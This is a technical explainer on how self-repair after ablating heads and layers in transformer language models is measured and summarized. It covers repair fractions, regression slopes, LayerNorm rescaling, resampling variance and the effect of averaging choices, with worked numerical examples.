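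When McGrath and colleagues plotted attention and MLP responses separately, attention played a considerably larger part for earlier ablated layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers that lowered the top token less than usual. They attribute the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but this breakdown suggests that the regression there mostly describes weaker suppression of the top token, with little sign of a later attention layer taking over.

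These slopes describe whole layers, and a layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects. If one head contributes 1.5 logits and another −1.0, the layer's direct effect is 0.5 logits, and the regression doesn't show how the model would respond to losing either head alone.

### How much each prompt counts

A regression avoids the main weakness of the repair fraction, which becomes erratic when D is close to zero. This is easiest to see for a line with no intercept, whose least-squares slope is

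β = Σ D_i · CE_i / Σ D_i²

Since D_i · CE_i equals D_i² · (CE_i / D_i), the slope is an average of the individual fractions CE_i / D_i, each weighted by the square of the direct effect. A prompt with a direct effect of 2 logits counts 400 times as much as one with 0.1. Here are three prompts, the first of which has an almost negligible direct effect:

| Direct effect | Compensatory effect | Fraction | Weight in a slope without an intercept |
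|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.001% |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 3.00 | 2.10 | 0.7 | 90% |

The plain average of the fractions is 2.1, which would suggest that the model restores twice what it lost. The slope is 0.69.

An ordinary regression line has an intercept, and its weights are slightly different. Its slope is

β = Σ (D_i − D̄)(CE_i − C̄E) / Σ (D_i − D̄)²

where the bars mark averages over prompts. The weight of a prompt now depends on its squared distance from the average direct effect. If most direct effects are small and a few are large, the average is low and the large ones still dominate. In the example, however, the average is 1.34, so the prompt with D = 0.01 has 38% of the weight and the one with D = 1 only about 2%. The slope is nevertheless 0.69 again, because the calculation never divides by the tiny direct effect.

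Heckman (2023), in *Theil Interpretation of Regression*, gives an equivalent description that doesn't refer to the average. Each pair of points defines a line, and the regression slope is a weighted average of the slopes of these lines, where each pair's weight is proportional to the squared difference between its two direct effects. Two prompts with nearly identical direct effects can have very different compensatory effects, which makes the line between them almost vertical, but such a pair has almost no weight.

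The same weighting makes the slope sensitive to extreme prompts. A single prompt with a direct effect of 10 logits, among hundreds near 1, can largely determine the slope. Random variation between the 15 replacements matters less. It mainly adds scatter to the compensatory effect, which lowers R² but doesn't bias the slope, because the direct effect on the horizontal axis comes from the ordinary run and doesn't depend on the replacements.

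The slope equals the share of the loss that the model offsets only if the intercept is close to zero. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.3, a direct effect of 3 logits produces 2.4 logits of compensation, or 80%. At 1 logit the repair is complete, and at 0.5 it is 130%, so the ablation raises the logit. Prompts with these three direct effects would all lie exactly on the same line. McGrath and colleagues plot the slope and the variance explained for each layer but not the intercept, so the 70% is best understood as the compensation for each additional logit of direct effect. A slope below 1 shows that T grows with D, but not that T is positive on every prompt.

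A straight-line fit can also hide a limit on compensation. Gupta and colleagues point out that heads which suppress the predicted name can at most stop suppressing it, so their compensation levels off near the amount they suppressed in the ordinary run. This was about 1.1 logits in Pythia 410M and only 0.2 in Pythia 12B. If a model completely offset any loss up to 1 logit and nothing beyond that, direct effects of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 would produce compensatory effects of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the fitted slope would be about 0.1. The slope alone would not show that the model fully repaired the two smallest losses and offset 47% of the total loss.

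McGrath and colleagues describe the relation in their data as approximately linear. The plotted points are better evidence for this than a high R², because a straight line fitted to a curve can also have a high R². For example, a line fitted to the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 explains 95% of the variance.

### Two toy circuits

The change in the MLP layers and the change in attention layer 20 both add to CE, but they are different events. McGrath and colleagues' two toy models, erasure and a true backup, isolate this difference. In both, the early component writes x, which equals u in the ordinary run, the later one writes f, and the output is

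y = x + f(x, u)

For erasure,

f = −x

For the backup,

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

| Quantity | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Second component in the ordinary run | −u | 0 |
| Output in the ordinary run | 0 | u |
| Second component after the ablation | 0 | u |
| Output after the ablation | 0 | u |
| Direct effect D | u | u |
| Total effect T | 0 | 0 |
| Compensatory effect CE | u | u |

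D and T are the same in both circuits, so anything calculated from them is also the same, including the difference, the fraction and the correlation across prompts. Measuring CE separately doesn't distinguish the circuits either. If u varies from prompt to prompt, both have a slope of 1 and a variance explained of 100%. The rows that differ are the output and the second component's contribution in the ordinary run, which is negative for erasure and zero for the backup.

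A partial ablation can separate these two circuits. When x is set to u/2, the erasing component writes −u/2 and the output stays at 0, whereas the backup switches on fully and the output rises to 1.5u. But a backup that filled exactly the gap, with f = u − x, would change by the same amount as the erasing component at every value of x, so a researcher would still need the component's contribution in the ordinary run to tell them apart. Ahmad and colleagues make the related point that a single deletion, as in a standard ablation, can't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion.

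Gupta and colleagues apply this distinction by measuring the logits that copy-suppression heads release separately from all other responses. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, release alone offset about 73% in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and little more than 10% in the 12-billion-parameter one. A smaller total effect in the small model therefore largely reflects that these heads were already suppressing the model's prediction before it was damaged.

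### Testing for erasure in ordinary runs

A negative contribution in the ordinary run does not establish erasure. Rushing and Nanda note that an earlier component could cause one later component to raise a logit and another to lower it, with no causal link between the two. Removing the component that raises the logit would then leave the other unchanged, so there would be no repair.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tests the link directly in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to a head in layer 0, and together they remove 90.7% of its output from the residual stream. The researchers prevented these six heads from reading the earlier head's output through their value inputs, which supply the content a head copies. The stream then retained 91% of that output after layer 2's attention, compared with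 12% in the ordinary run. About 85% of the erasure in that layer therefore depended on reading the earlier head's output.

Similar opposition is common between neighbouring layers of larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which layers write (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Across about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged around −0.2 in five of seven model families, while layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

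Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause. They removed the previous layer's output from the input of the next MLP and measured how much the MLP's output changed along that direction. This separates the MLP's response to the previous layer from what it would have written anyway. In all ten models with gated MLPs, in which one set of inputs controls how much of another passes through, the MLP opposed the previous layer's output less strongly than it opposed the same layer's output at a different token. Its response was therefore not specific to what the previous layer had just written. On average, the next MLP counteracted between 15% and 46% of whatever was written into the stream.

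Most of this comes from the activation functions SiLU and GELU, which are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a "closed" gate still lets through a small amount with its sign reversed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of the function. The average similarity between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas it was −0.170 after the same training with the function intact.

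General opposition of this kind would look like self-repair in a regression. Suppose an MLP subtracts 30% of everything it reads. Ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would stop the MLP from subtracting 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the slope even though the MLP has no special role in recalling the fact. Some of the compensation in Chinchilla 7B could have this origin, but the evidence is indirect. McGrath and colleagues describe its MLPs as plain two-layer networks without gates, and opposition varies among models with such MLPs. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found strong opposition in Pythia-160M and none in Meta's OPT-1.3B. Their averages also cover many directions, and even gated MLPs amplified between a fifth and a third of them, so their averages don't show what happens along the one direction that determines the top token's logit.

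## Single heads on ordinary text: averages against individual tokens

Ablating a whole layer can't show how a model responds to losing one head, and short factual prompts may not resemble most of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated attention heads one at a time on the Pile, the large and varied text collection that Pythia was trained on. In their main experiment, they tested every head of Pythia-1B on one million tokens. They then studied other models, including GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B, using fewer tokens for models outside the Pythia and GPT-2 families.

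At each position they measured the centred logit of the token that comes next in the text. McGrath and colleagues had used the token that the model ranked first, and on ordinary text these tokens often differ. A head that supports a plausible but wrong continuation can therefore have a zero or negative direct effect, even if it doesn't suppress the model's prediction.

The replacement output came from a run on unrelated text. The paper doesn't mention restricting the replacement to a single position, so the researchers probably replaced the head's output throughout the text. If so, the total effect on a token includes changes in later heads that read altered information from earlier positions. The direct effect on that token excludes these changes, so they make T larger or smaller for reasons unrelated to the head's own contribution at that position.

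### Reading the plot of direct effect against logit change

Rushing and Nanda plot each head of Pythia-1B as a point. The horizontal axis shows the head's average direct effect, and the vertical axis shows the average change in the correct token's logit after the head is ablated. This change is −T, so a head whose ablation lowers the logit appears below zero. Heads with no repair lie on the line y = −x, because ablating them lowers the logit by exactly their direct effect.

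A point's height above this line is D − T, the self-repair. The head from the earlier example, with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, would be at (0.5, −0.2), which is 0.3 above the line's value of −0.5. Points between the line and the horizontal axis show partial repair, and points on the axis show full repair. Points above the axis show overcorrection, where the ablation has raised the logit. Points below the line show amplification, where the ablation has lowered the logit by more than the direct effect. For heads with a negative direct effect, the line is above the axis, so overcorrection appears below the axis and amplification appears above the line.

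Many heads in Pythia-1B show partial repair, including heads in the last layer. No later component can respond to ablating a last-layer head, because Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel on the same input. Only the normalization scale can change. The other models also showed average repair in many of the later heads, but in widely varying amounts. The 70% figure that McGrath and colleagues reported for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B therefore does not apply to every late head.

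The repair was also incomplete on average, since ablating these heads still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for using ablation to decide which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they would still stand out even if repair hid half of their effect. The risk is greater for borderline heads. A researcher might keep one and discard another only because the model compensates for them to different degrees.

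### Four heads of Pythia-410M, token by token

The averages hide a lot of variation. Rushing and Nanda hand-picked four heads of Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each, on the same axes as before. The plots illustrate different patterns but don't show how common each one is.

Heads 22.11 and 20.6 both show repair on average, but the amount varies widely from token to token. On some tokens there is almost no repair. On others, the measured repair is far larger than the head's direct effect, so the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this overcorrection, and they describe self-repair on ordinary text as imperfect and noisy.

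For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the plots show no clear relation between the direct effect and the logit change. McGrath and colleagues had already found poor correlations for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the cause was the drastic step of removing an entire layer. The result for single heads counts against that explanation. Rushing and Nanda find the lack of a clear relation unsurprising for heads with little direct effect, but 20.14 has substantial direct effects, and they suggest that the model may repair some such heads almost completely.

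If T stays the same while D rises by one logit, then R = D − T also rises by one logit. But this only shows that the *additional* direct effect is fully offset. If ablating a head lowered the logit by 0.4 on every token, the points would form a flat band below the axis, and the repair would be incomplete throughout. A flat band suggests full repair only if it is centred on the axis.

Plotting R against D wouldn't establish whether the response is regular, because R contains D. If T were a random number unrelated to the head's direct effect, a plot of D − T against D would still have an average slope of 1, which could easily be mistaken for a regular response. Rushing and Nanda's choice of axes avoids this problem, as does McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect, which leaves out the ablated layer's own direct effect.

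Head 23.1 is in the last of Pythia-410M's 24 layers, so no later head or MLP layer can respond to its removal. The scatter in its plot must come from the normalization scale and from the replacement output, which may raise or lower the correct token's logit. A wide scatter alone therefore does not show that later components respond erratically.

### What averaging does to a difference

The mean of R is the mean of D minus the mean of T, and it avoids the extreme values that fractions can produce. The trouble is that positive and negative values cancel. Here are four invented tokens for a single head:

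| Token | Direct effect D | Total effect T | Self-repair R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In a plot of averages, this head would lie exactly on the line of no repair, even though its total effect differs from its direct effect by at least 0.4 logits on every token. The model partly repairs the loss on tokens 1 and 2, but the ablation does additional damage on tokens 3 and 4. The mean absolute value of R is 0.5 logits, as large as the average direct effect.

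An average in the region of partial repair is ambiguous in a similar way. If a head's direct effect is always 0.5 and its average total effect is 0.25, the model might offset half of the loss on every token, or all of the loss on half of the tokens and none on the others. A researcher needs to know which is true to predict how an ablation will affect a particular sentence, but can't tell from the two averages.

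Cancellation can also hide regular repair, as in the earlier example of a positive and a negative head whose repairs averaged zero. On ordinary text this can happen within one head, which may help the correct token in one place and work against it in another. Its average D, T and R may then all be close to zero, which places it near the origin, like a head that does nothing. Averaging separately over tokens with positive and negative direct effects would reveal the repair.

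### Differences between tokens and differences between replacements

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair noisy, meaning that it varies a lot from token to token. The model is deterministic here, so running it again with the same text and the same replacement output gives the same result. Results can differ because of the text itself or because of the unrelated text that supplies the replacement output. Only differences due to the text itself show that the model repairs some predictions more than others.

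The replacement affects the token plots in two ways. First, Rushing and Nanda often plot a head's ordinary direct effect instead of D, and so leave out what the replacement contributes. This approximation is much safer for an average than for a single token. If the replacement happens to add 0.3 logits to the correct token, the point moves up by 0.3 and looks like repair, though no other component has responded. Calculating D exactly for each token removes this part of the scatter. Second, even with exact D, later components may respond differently to different replacements, so R can depend on which replacement is used.

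McGrath and colleagues saw variation among their 15 replacements and concluded that resample ablation needs a reasonably large sample. Rushing and Nanda describe a single replacement run and don't report averaging over several, so their token plots probably combine both sources of variation.

Repeating the ablation on each token with several replacements would separate them. If k is the number of replacements per token, and the researcher averages R over them, then

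variance of R across tokens = variance due to tokens + (variance due to replacements) / k

Suppose that with one replacement per token, R has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across tokens, or a variance of 0.25. Repeated replacements on the same token give a standard deviation of 0.4, or a variance of 0.16. Differences between tokens then account for the remaining variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging R over 15 replacements per token would lower the observed standard deviation to about 0.32, close to the true 0.3.

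To estimate a head's average repair with a fixed number of runs, it is best to use a new token for each run, because averaging over the runs then reduces both kinds of variation. One replacement per token is therefore sensible for the million-token averages, but it is too few for measuring repair on a particular token, where it would leave an error of about 0.4 logits in the example above. Fifteen replacements would reduce that error to about 0.1.

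Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the replacement's effect is predictable from what the replacement contains, so calling it "noise" can also be misleading. They studied neurons that signal whether a model classifies a statement as true or false. Replacing a neuron's value with one from another statement of the same kind hardly changes it, while a value from a statement of the opposite kind reverses the signal. On their scale, the ordinary value is +1 and the opposite one is −1, so a balanced set of replacements gives each about half the time. This alone produces a variance of about 1, and the measured variances ranged from 1.35 to 2.48.

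An average over such replacements might suggest that the ablation removes the signal, even though half of the runs leave it in place and the other half reverse it. A later component that reads the neuron's signal will vary accordingly, and by more if it depends more strongly on the neuron. Replacements from the Pile are less likely to split so neatly, but the example shows why using more replacements doesn't solve every problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends testing a range of replacement prompts because different prompts provide different information about the model. Reporting results separately for each type of replacement preserves that information.

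### Keeping the top 2% of tokens

Most heads contribute noticeably to the correct token on only a small share of ordinary text, so an average over a million tokens consists mostly of cases where the head contributes almost nothing that could be repaired. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and kept the top 2%, or 20,000 tokens. They compared heads across models using averages over these tokens.

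The filter makes R easier to interpret, since on tokens where the head clearly helps, a positive R means the model offset some of the loss. It also changes the result considerably. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 1.5 logits on two tokens out of 100, where the model repairs 0.9. On the other 98 tokens, its direct effect is 0.01 and its total effect is 0.03, so R is −0.02.

| Tokens included | Mean D | Mean T | Mean R |
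|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.040 | 0.041 | −0.002 |
| Top 2% by direct effect | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both rows are correct. The head shows almost no repair over the whole text, and 60% repair on the tokens where it contributes most. A claim that self-repair "occurs across the Pile" could refer to either row, so it is ambiguous unless it specifies the filter.

On the selected tokens, where one head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too. Removing the head is then more likely to shrink the residual stream, which changes the normalization scale and raises the remaining logit. Rushing and Nanda expect this kind of repair to be stronger on the selected tokens, so selection may change the relative importance of different repair mechanisms as well as the total amount of repair.

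Each head also has its own top 2% of tokens. If one head specializes in names and another in closing brackets, their filtered averages cover different kinds of tokens, and a difference between them may reflect the kind of prediction as much as the head. A weak head's top 2% might also include tokens with a direct effect of only 0.05 logits, whereas Rushing and Nanda regard direct effects above 1 logit as significant in many models. Reporting the average direct effect of the selected tokens would make this visible.

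Selecting tokens by the amount of *repair* would be much more misleading as evidence that repair exists. If R were normally distributed over all tokens with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the 2% of tokens with the highest R would still average about 0.73 logits. Rushing and Nanda select tokens this way in one experiment on head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, keeping those where the last MLP layer repaired the most, to find out which neurons were responsible. On many of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most had been lowering the correct token's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. This sample is useful for studying how strong MLP repair happens, but it can't show how often it happens.

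### Counting how often one neuron repairs a head

Rushing and Nanda summarized the neurons' contributions by frequency because a single average would hide so much. They chose one late head with a large average direct effect in each of Llama-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. On the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest, they measured how much ablating the head changed the direct effect of each neuron in the final MLP layer, and divided this change by the head's direct effect. They then ranked the neurons on each token and counted how often the neuron at each rank, from first to fiftieth, repaired at least 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the head's effect.

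For head 30.8 of Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired at least 10% on over 40% of the selected tokens. This is a large contribution from one neuron in a layer of 11,008, and it suggests that a few neurons can do much of the repair. But the count covers only the 2% of tokens on which the head was unusually influential, and 40% of those is 0.8% of all tokens.

The "top neuron" is whichever neuron repairs the most on a given token, so it can differ between tokens. Among the tokens with the greatest repair for head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of them. The Llama result therefore doesn't mean that the model has one dedicated backup neuron for head 30.8. The largest of 11,008 changes would also tend to be positive even if the changes averaged zero, so a fair test would compare the top neuron's change with the largest change expected from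 random variation alone.

The shares of the top few neurons can add up to more than 100% of the layer's net repair, because other neurons can cancel some of what the top ones contribute. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely change, while the other 40% make mostly small changes in both directions. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of the layer's total absolute change.

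Using a frequency keeps one extreme token from counting more than any other, but it doesn't show how far each token is above or below the threshold. Suppose one neuron repairs 11% of a head's effect on 40 tokens out of 100, another repairs 60% on 40 tokens, and neither repairs anything on the remaining tokens. Both pass the 10% threshold on 40% of tokens, but their average shares are 4.4% and 24%. Using five thresholds, as Rushing and Nanda did, recovers some of this information, because only the second neuron would also pass the 50% threshold.

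### Threshold counts within an attention head

Some threshold counts of "self-repair" measure something other than D − T. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an effect within a single attention head. A head gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the positions' values. If one score is ablated, the softmax moves its weight to the other positions. If those positions contain much the same information as the ablated one, the output hardly changes.

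In the paper's example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Ablating either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both moves the weight to the third position and changes the output. The compensation happens in the same step as the ablation, before any later component runs.

Edin and colleagues used three criteria to find such cases in real models. Each set of attention weights had to contain at least one of the top 1% by estimated importance, calculated by multiplying each weight by g, the rate at which the output logit changes with that weight. At least two positions in the set had to have weights above 0.01, and the values of g at those positions had to be similar, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.1.

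Every input showed attention self-repair by these criteria, and the average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In the selected cases from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. This is good evidence that the criteria pick out real compensation, because the selection used gradients while this check used actual ablations.

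The number of cases is less informative because it depends on the threshold the researchers choose. Two positions with g values of 1.0 and 1.15 count as self-repair at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.05, while values of 1.0 and 1.3 count only at 0.2. When Edin and colleagues tried all three thresholds on Llama-3.2 1B, with one fact-checking dataset and one hate speech dataset, looser thresholds added cases with weaker self-repair but did not change the finding that such compensation exists. They describe their thresholds as a way to get a countable set of examples for plotting, and they report this sensitivity test only for the similarity criterion.

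A higher count doesn't necessarily mean stronger repair, because longer inputs have many more attention weights and so more candidates in the top 1%. Average input length ranges from 78 to 1,184 tokens across the datasets. Dividing the number of cases by the number of candidates would make inputs and models easier to compare. That share still couldn't be converted into a repair fraction, because the calculation includes neither the head's direct effect on the logit nor the total effect of removing the head.

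## The LayerNorm share: dividing by direct effects close to zero

A model can offset part of an ablation through its normalization scale alone, as with the last-layer heads of Pythia-1B. In one test of this LayerNorm repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze every later component. Letting the normalization scale change, rather than freezing it too, recovered a significant part of the lost logit. They had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

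The estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect involves dividing by direct effects that can be close to zero, and it depends heavily on how a researcher handles those cases.

### How rescaling raises a logit

Take a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so that its output goes straight into the final residual stream. Let S be the normalization scale in the ordinary run and S′ the scale after the ablation. With r for the residual stream, Δh for the change in the head's output and w for the right token's vector, the two logits are

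logit = (w · r) / S

ablated logit = (w · r + w · Δh) / S′

These leave out the constant b, which the scale doesn't affect. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the ordinary scale, is ΔDE = (w · Δh) / S. Substituting this into the second line gives

ablated logit = (S / S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the ordinary logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) · logit + (S / S′) · ΔDE

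The term with "logit" rescales the prediction that was already there, and the term with ΔDE rescales the loss. If the scale stays the same, Δlogit equals ΔDE and there is no repair. Since ΔDE is −D, the self-repair Δlogit − ΔDE comes to

R = (S / S′ − 1) · (logit − D)

This is the normalization term N from the analysis of Chinchilla 7B, in the special case where the later layers contribute no compensation.

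Rushing and Nanda illustrate the size of the effect with a ratio S / S′ of 1.02, meaning the scale shrinks by about 2%. If the logits of two tokens differ by 10, rescaling alone widens the gap by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 logits. Their example ignores the head's own contribution to the gap. If the head contributed 1 of the 10 logits, only 9 would be rescaled, and the repair would be 0.18.

Rescaling multiplies all the logits that remain after ablation by the same number, so it makes the model more confident without changing which token leads. If ablation puts a wrong token ahead, rescaling can't restore the right one. Suppose the right name leads by 1 logit and the ablated head contributed 1.5 to that lead. After ablation, the wrong name leads by 0.5, and a rescaling ratio of 1.02 increases its lead to 0.51.

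The scale usually shrinks because it is proportional to the length of the residual stream. If a head writes c, removing it changes the squared length from |r|² to

|r − c|² = |r|² − 2(r · c) + |c|²

The stream becomes shorter whenever r · c is more than half of |c|², which happens when the head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the model. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda checked head 11.2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank 90.66% of the time under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation.

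Zero ablation can also change the scale by more. For another head in the same layer, it shortened the residual stream by around 5%. When the logit is 10, a change of that size shifts it by about 0.5, which is enough to cancel a moderate direct effect. In that layer, zeroing a head with a positive direct effect sometimes raised the logit. However, the type of ablation made a large difference for one last-layer head of GPT-2 small and very little for another.

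### Attention, MLP and the leftover

Ablating an earlier head also changes what later components write. Rushing and Nanda therefore split the repair into three parts:

R = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + leftover

LayerNorm's share is the repair left over after subtracting the shares of later attention heads and MLP layers. Suppose a logit is 8 and the ablated head's direct effect is 1. After the ablation, later heads raise their contribution by 0.2 and later MLP layers by 0.3, so the contributions add up to 7.5. If S / S′, the ratio of the LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after, is 1.02, the actual logit is 7.65. The total effect is then 0.35 and the repair is 0.65, of which attention accounts for 0.2, the MLP layers for 0.3 and LayerNorm for 0.15.

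The split depends on measuring every direct effect with the ordinary scale. With the new scale, each later component would seem to contribute 2% more, so part of the rescaling would count as attention or MLP repair. Because LayerNorm's part is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other terms. For example, if a researcher approximates D by the head's ordinary direct effect, the remainder will include whatever the replacement output contributes to the correct token.

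The LayerNorm share varies between experiments. In Gupta and colleagues' GPT-2 XL experiment, the change of scale accounted for about 14% of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, but they were swapping signals between true and false statements, not deleting a component. They still advise controlling for the scale in deletion experiments.

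### How Rushing and Nanda arrived at 30%

Rushing and Nanda expressed LayerNorm's contribution as a share by dividing the leftover on each token by the head's direct effect on that token. They clipped these fractions to between 0% and 100%, then averaged them over the top 2% of tokens for each head. In most of the models, many layers had averages of around 30%, though individual heads within a layer differed greatly. The researchers recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

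They took these steps because the raw fractions were unusable. An appendix shows the averages over all tokens with no cap, and these are so extreme that we can learn little from them about any head. The filter and the cap both differ in this comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the more moderate result.

The formula for a last-layer head explains why the raw fractions are extreme. Here is the repair for a logit of 10 and a ratio S / S′ of 1.02, with heads of different direct effects:

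| Direct effect D | LayerNorm repair | Repair divided by D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 20 |
| −0.01 | 0.200 | −20 |

The repair is almost the same in every row, but the fraction ranges from −20 to 20. A head with almost no direct effect can still change the scale considerably, because the scale depends on the head's whole output, while D measures only the part along the correct token's direction.

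Adding more tokens doesn't solve the problem. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio has no expected value if its denominator is normally distributed, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. If the numerator and denominator are independent and both are normally distributed around zero, the average of a million ratios varies as much as a single ratio. Direct effects needn't be normally distributed, but the same difficulty arises whenever many of them lie close to zero on both sides.

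Franz also warns against using a ratio for a relationship that doesn't pass through zero. In a medical example from a 1949 paper by Tanner, the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat rises with body weight, but a straight line through the data has a positive intercept. Doctors who used the average ratio of volume to weight as their standard would have placed the average light person above it and the average heavy person below it, although both were healthy. LayerNorm repair also has a positive intercept. In the table, a head with no direct effect would still produce 0.2 logits of repair, so weak heads have high fractions and strong heads have low ones even though the model treats them the same way.

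### Two readings of the capped average

Rushing and Nanda point out that their 30% could also mean that LayerNorm repair is larger than the head's direct effect on 30% of tokens. Because the fraction is capped on each token, the average would be 30% if LayerNorm offset 30% of the direct effect on every token, but also if it offset 500% on three tokens out of ten and zero or a negative percentage on the rest.

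The capped average is the share of tokens at or above 100%, plus whatever the tokens between 0 and 100% contribute. The share of tokens on which LayerNorm repair fully offsets the direct effect therefore can't be higher than the capped average, but it could be much lower. The alternative reading also doesn't quite match the calculation, because Rushing and Nanda's wording refers to the magnitude of the repair, which would include a fraction of −500%, while the cap turns that fraction into zero.

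The paper is inconsistent about what the 30% is a share of. The section that derives it and the appendix call it a share of the head's *direct effect*, which matches the calculation. The introduction and the discussion call it a share of the *self-repair*. In the example with a leftover of 0.15 logits, LayerNorm offsets 15% of the direct effect but accounts for 23% of the repair. The two shares are equal only if the repair equals the direct effect. A share of the self-repair would also need a separate calculation that divides by R, which is close to zero or negative on many tokens.

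### Five prompts and six summaries

The choice of summary matters for any repair fraction, including the total. Here are five invented prompts for one head:

| Prompt | Direct effect D | Total effect T | Self-repair R | Fraction R / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 6 |

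Prompts 4 and 5 have by far the largest fractions, even though the head barely contributes to them. The next table summarizes these data in six ways. Its last column repeats each calculation with the direct effect on prompt 5 changed from −0.02 to +0.02, a trivial difference in what the head does.

| Summary | Question it answers | Result | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | What is the average fraction if every prompt counts equally? | 3.38 | 1.38 |
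| Ratio of means | How much of the total direct effect does the model offset? | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Median ratio | Which fraction is in the middle of the ranking? | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Capped mean | What is the average after limiting every fraction to between 0 and 1? | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Slope through the origin | Which single multiple of D best predicts R in logits? | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mean of ratios where D is at least 0.5 | What is the average fraction on prompts where the head clearly helps? | 0.30 | 0.30 |

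All six results are correct, and they range from 30% to 338%. The mean of ratios implies that the model restored more than three times its loss, but it actually restored 1.68 of the 3.50 logits it lost. Prompts 4 and 5 cause nearly all of the difference.

The ratio of means divides the average repair by the average direct effect. This is equivalent to weighting each fraction by D, so the two small prompts have little influence. The slope through the origin uses the D² weights described for Chinchilla 7B, which give prompt 1 76% of the total weight. The filtered mean excludes the small prompts and counts the other three equally, so the amplification on prompt 3 has as much influence as the repair on prompt 1. On those three prompts, the ratio of means is 0.46, while the filtered mean is 0.30. The filtered mean also depends on its threshold, and requiring a direct effect of at least 1 would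 raise it to 0.55.

The median resists extreme values, but it doesn't reflect how many logits each fraction represents. A fraction of 10 on prompt 4 affects it as much as a fraction of 0.7 would on a prompt with a direct effect of 3, because both are above the median. If a head has a negligible direct effect on most prompts, its median mainly describes those prompts.

The choice between these averages also depends on how the repair scatters around a fixed fraction of D. When all direct effects are positive, the best least-squares estimate is the slope if the scatter is the same size at every D, the ratio of means if the variance of the scatter is proportional to D, and the mean of ratios if its standard deviation is. Franz accepts the mean of ratios only in the last case, and only if the denominators stay well away from zero. LayerNorm repair meets neither requirement, because it varies with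 the scale and the logit even when D is tiny.

The same choice affects a well-known result on the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating the rest of the model and reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. They averaged the logit differences before dividing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher values. On a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

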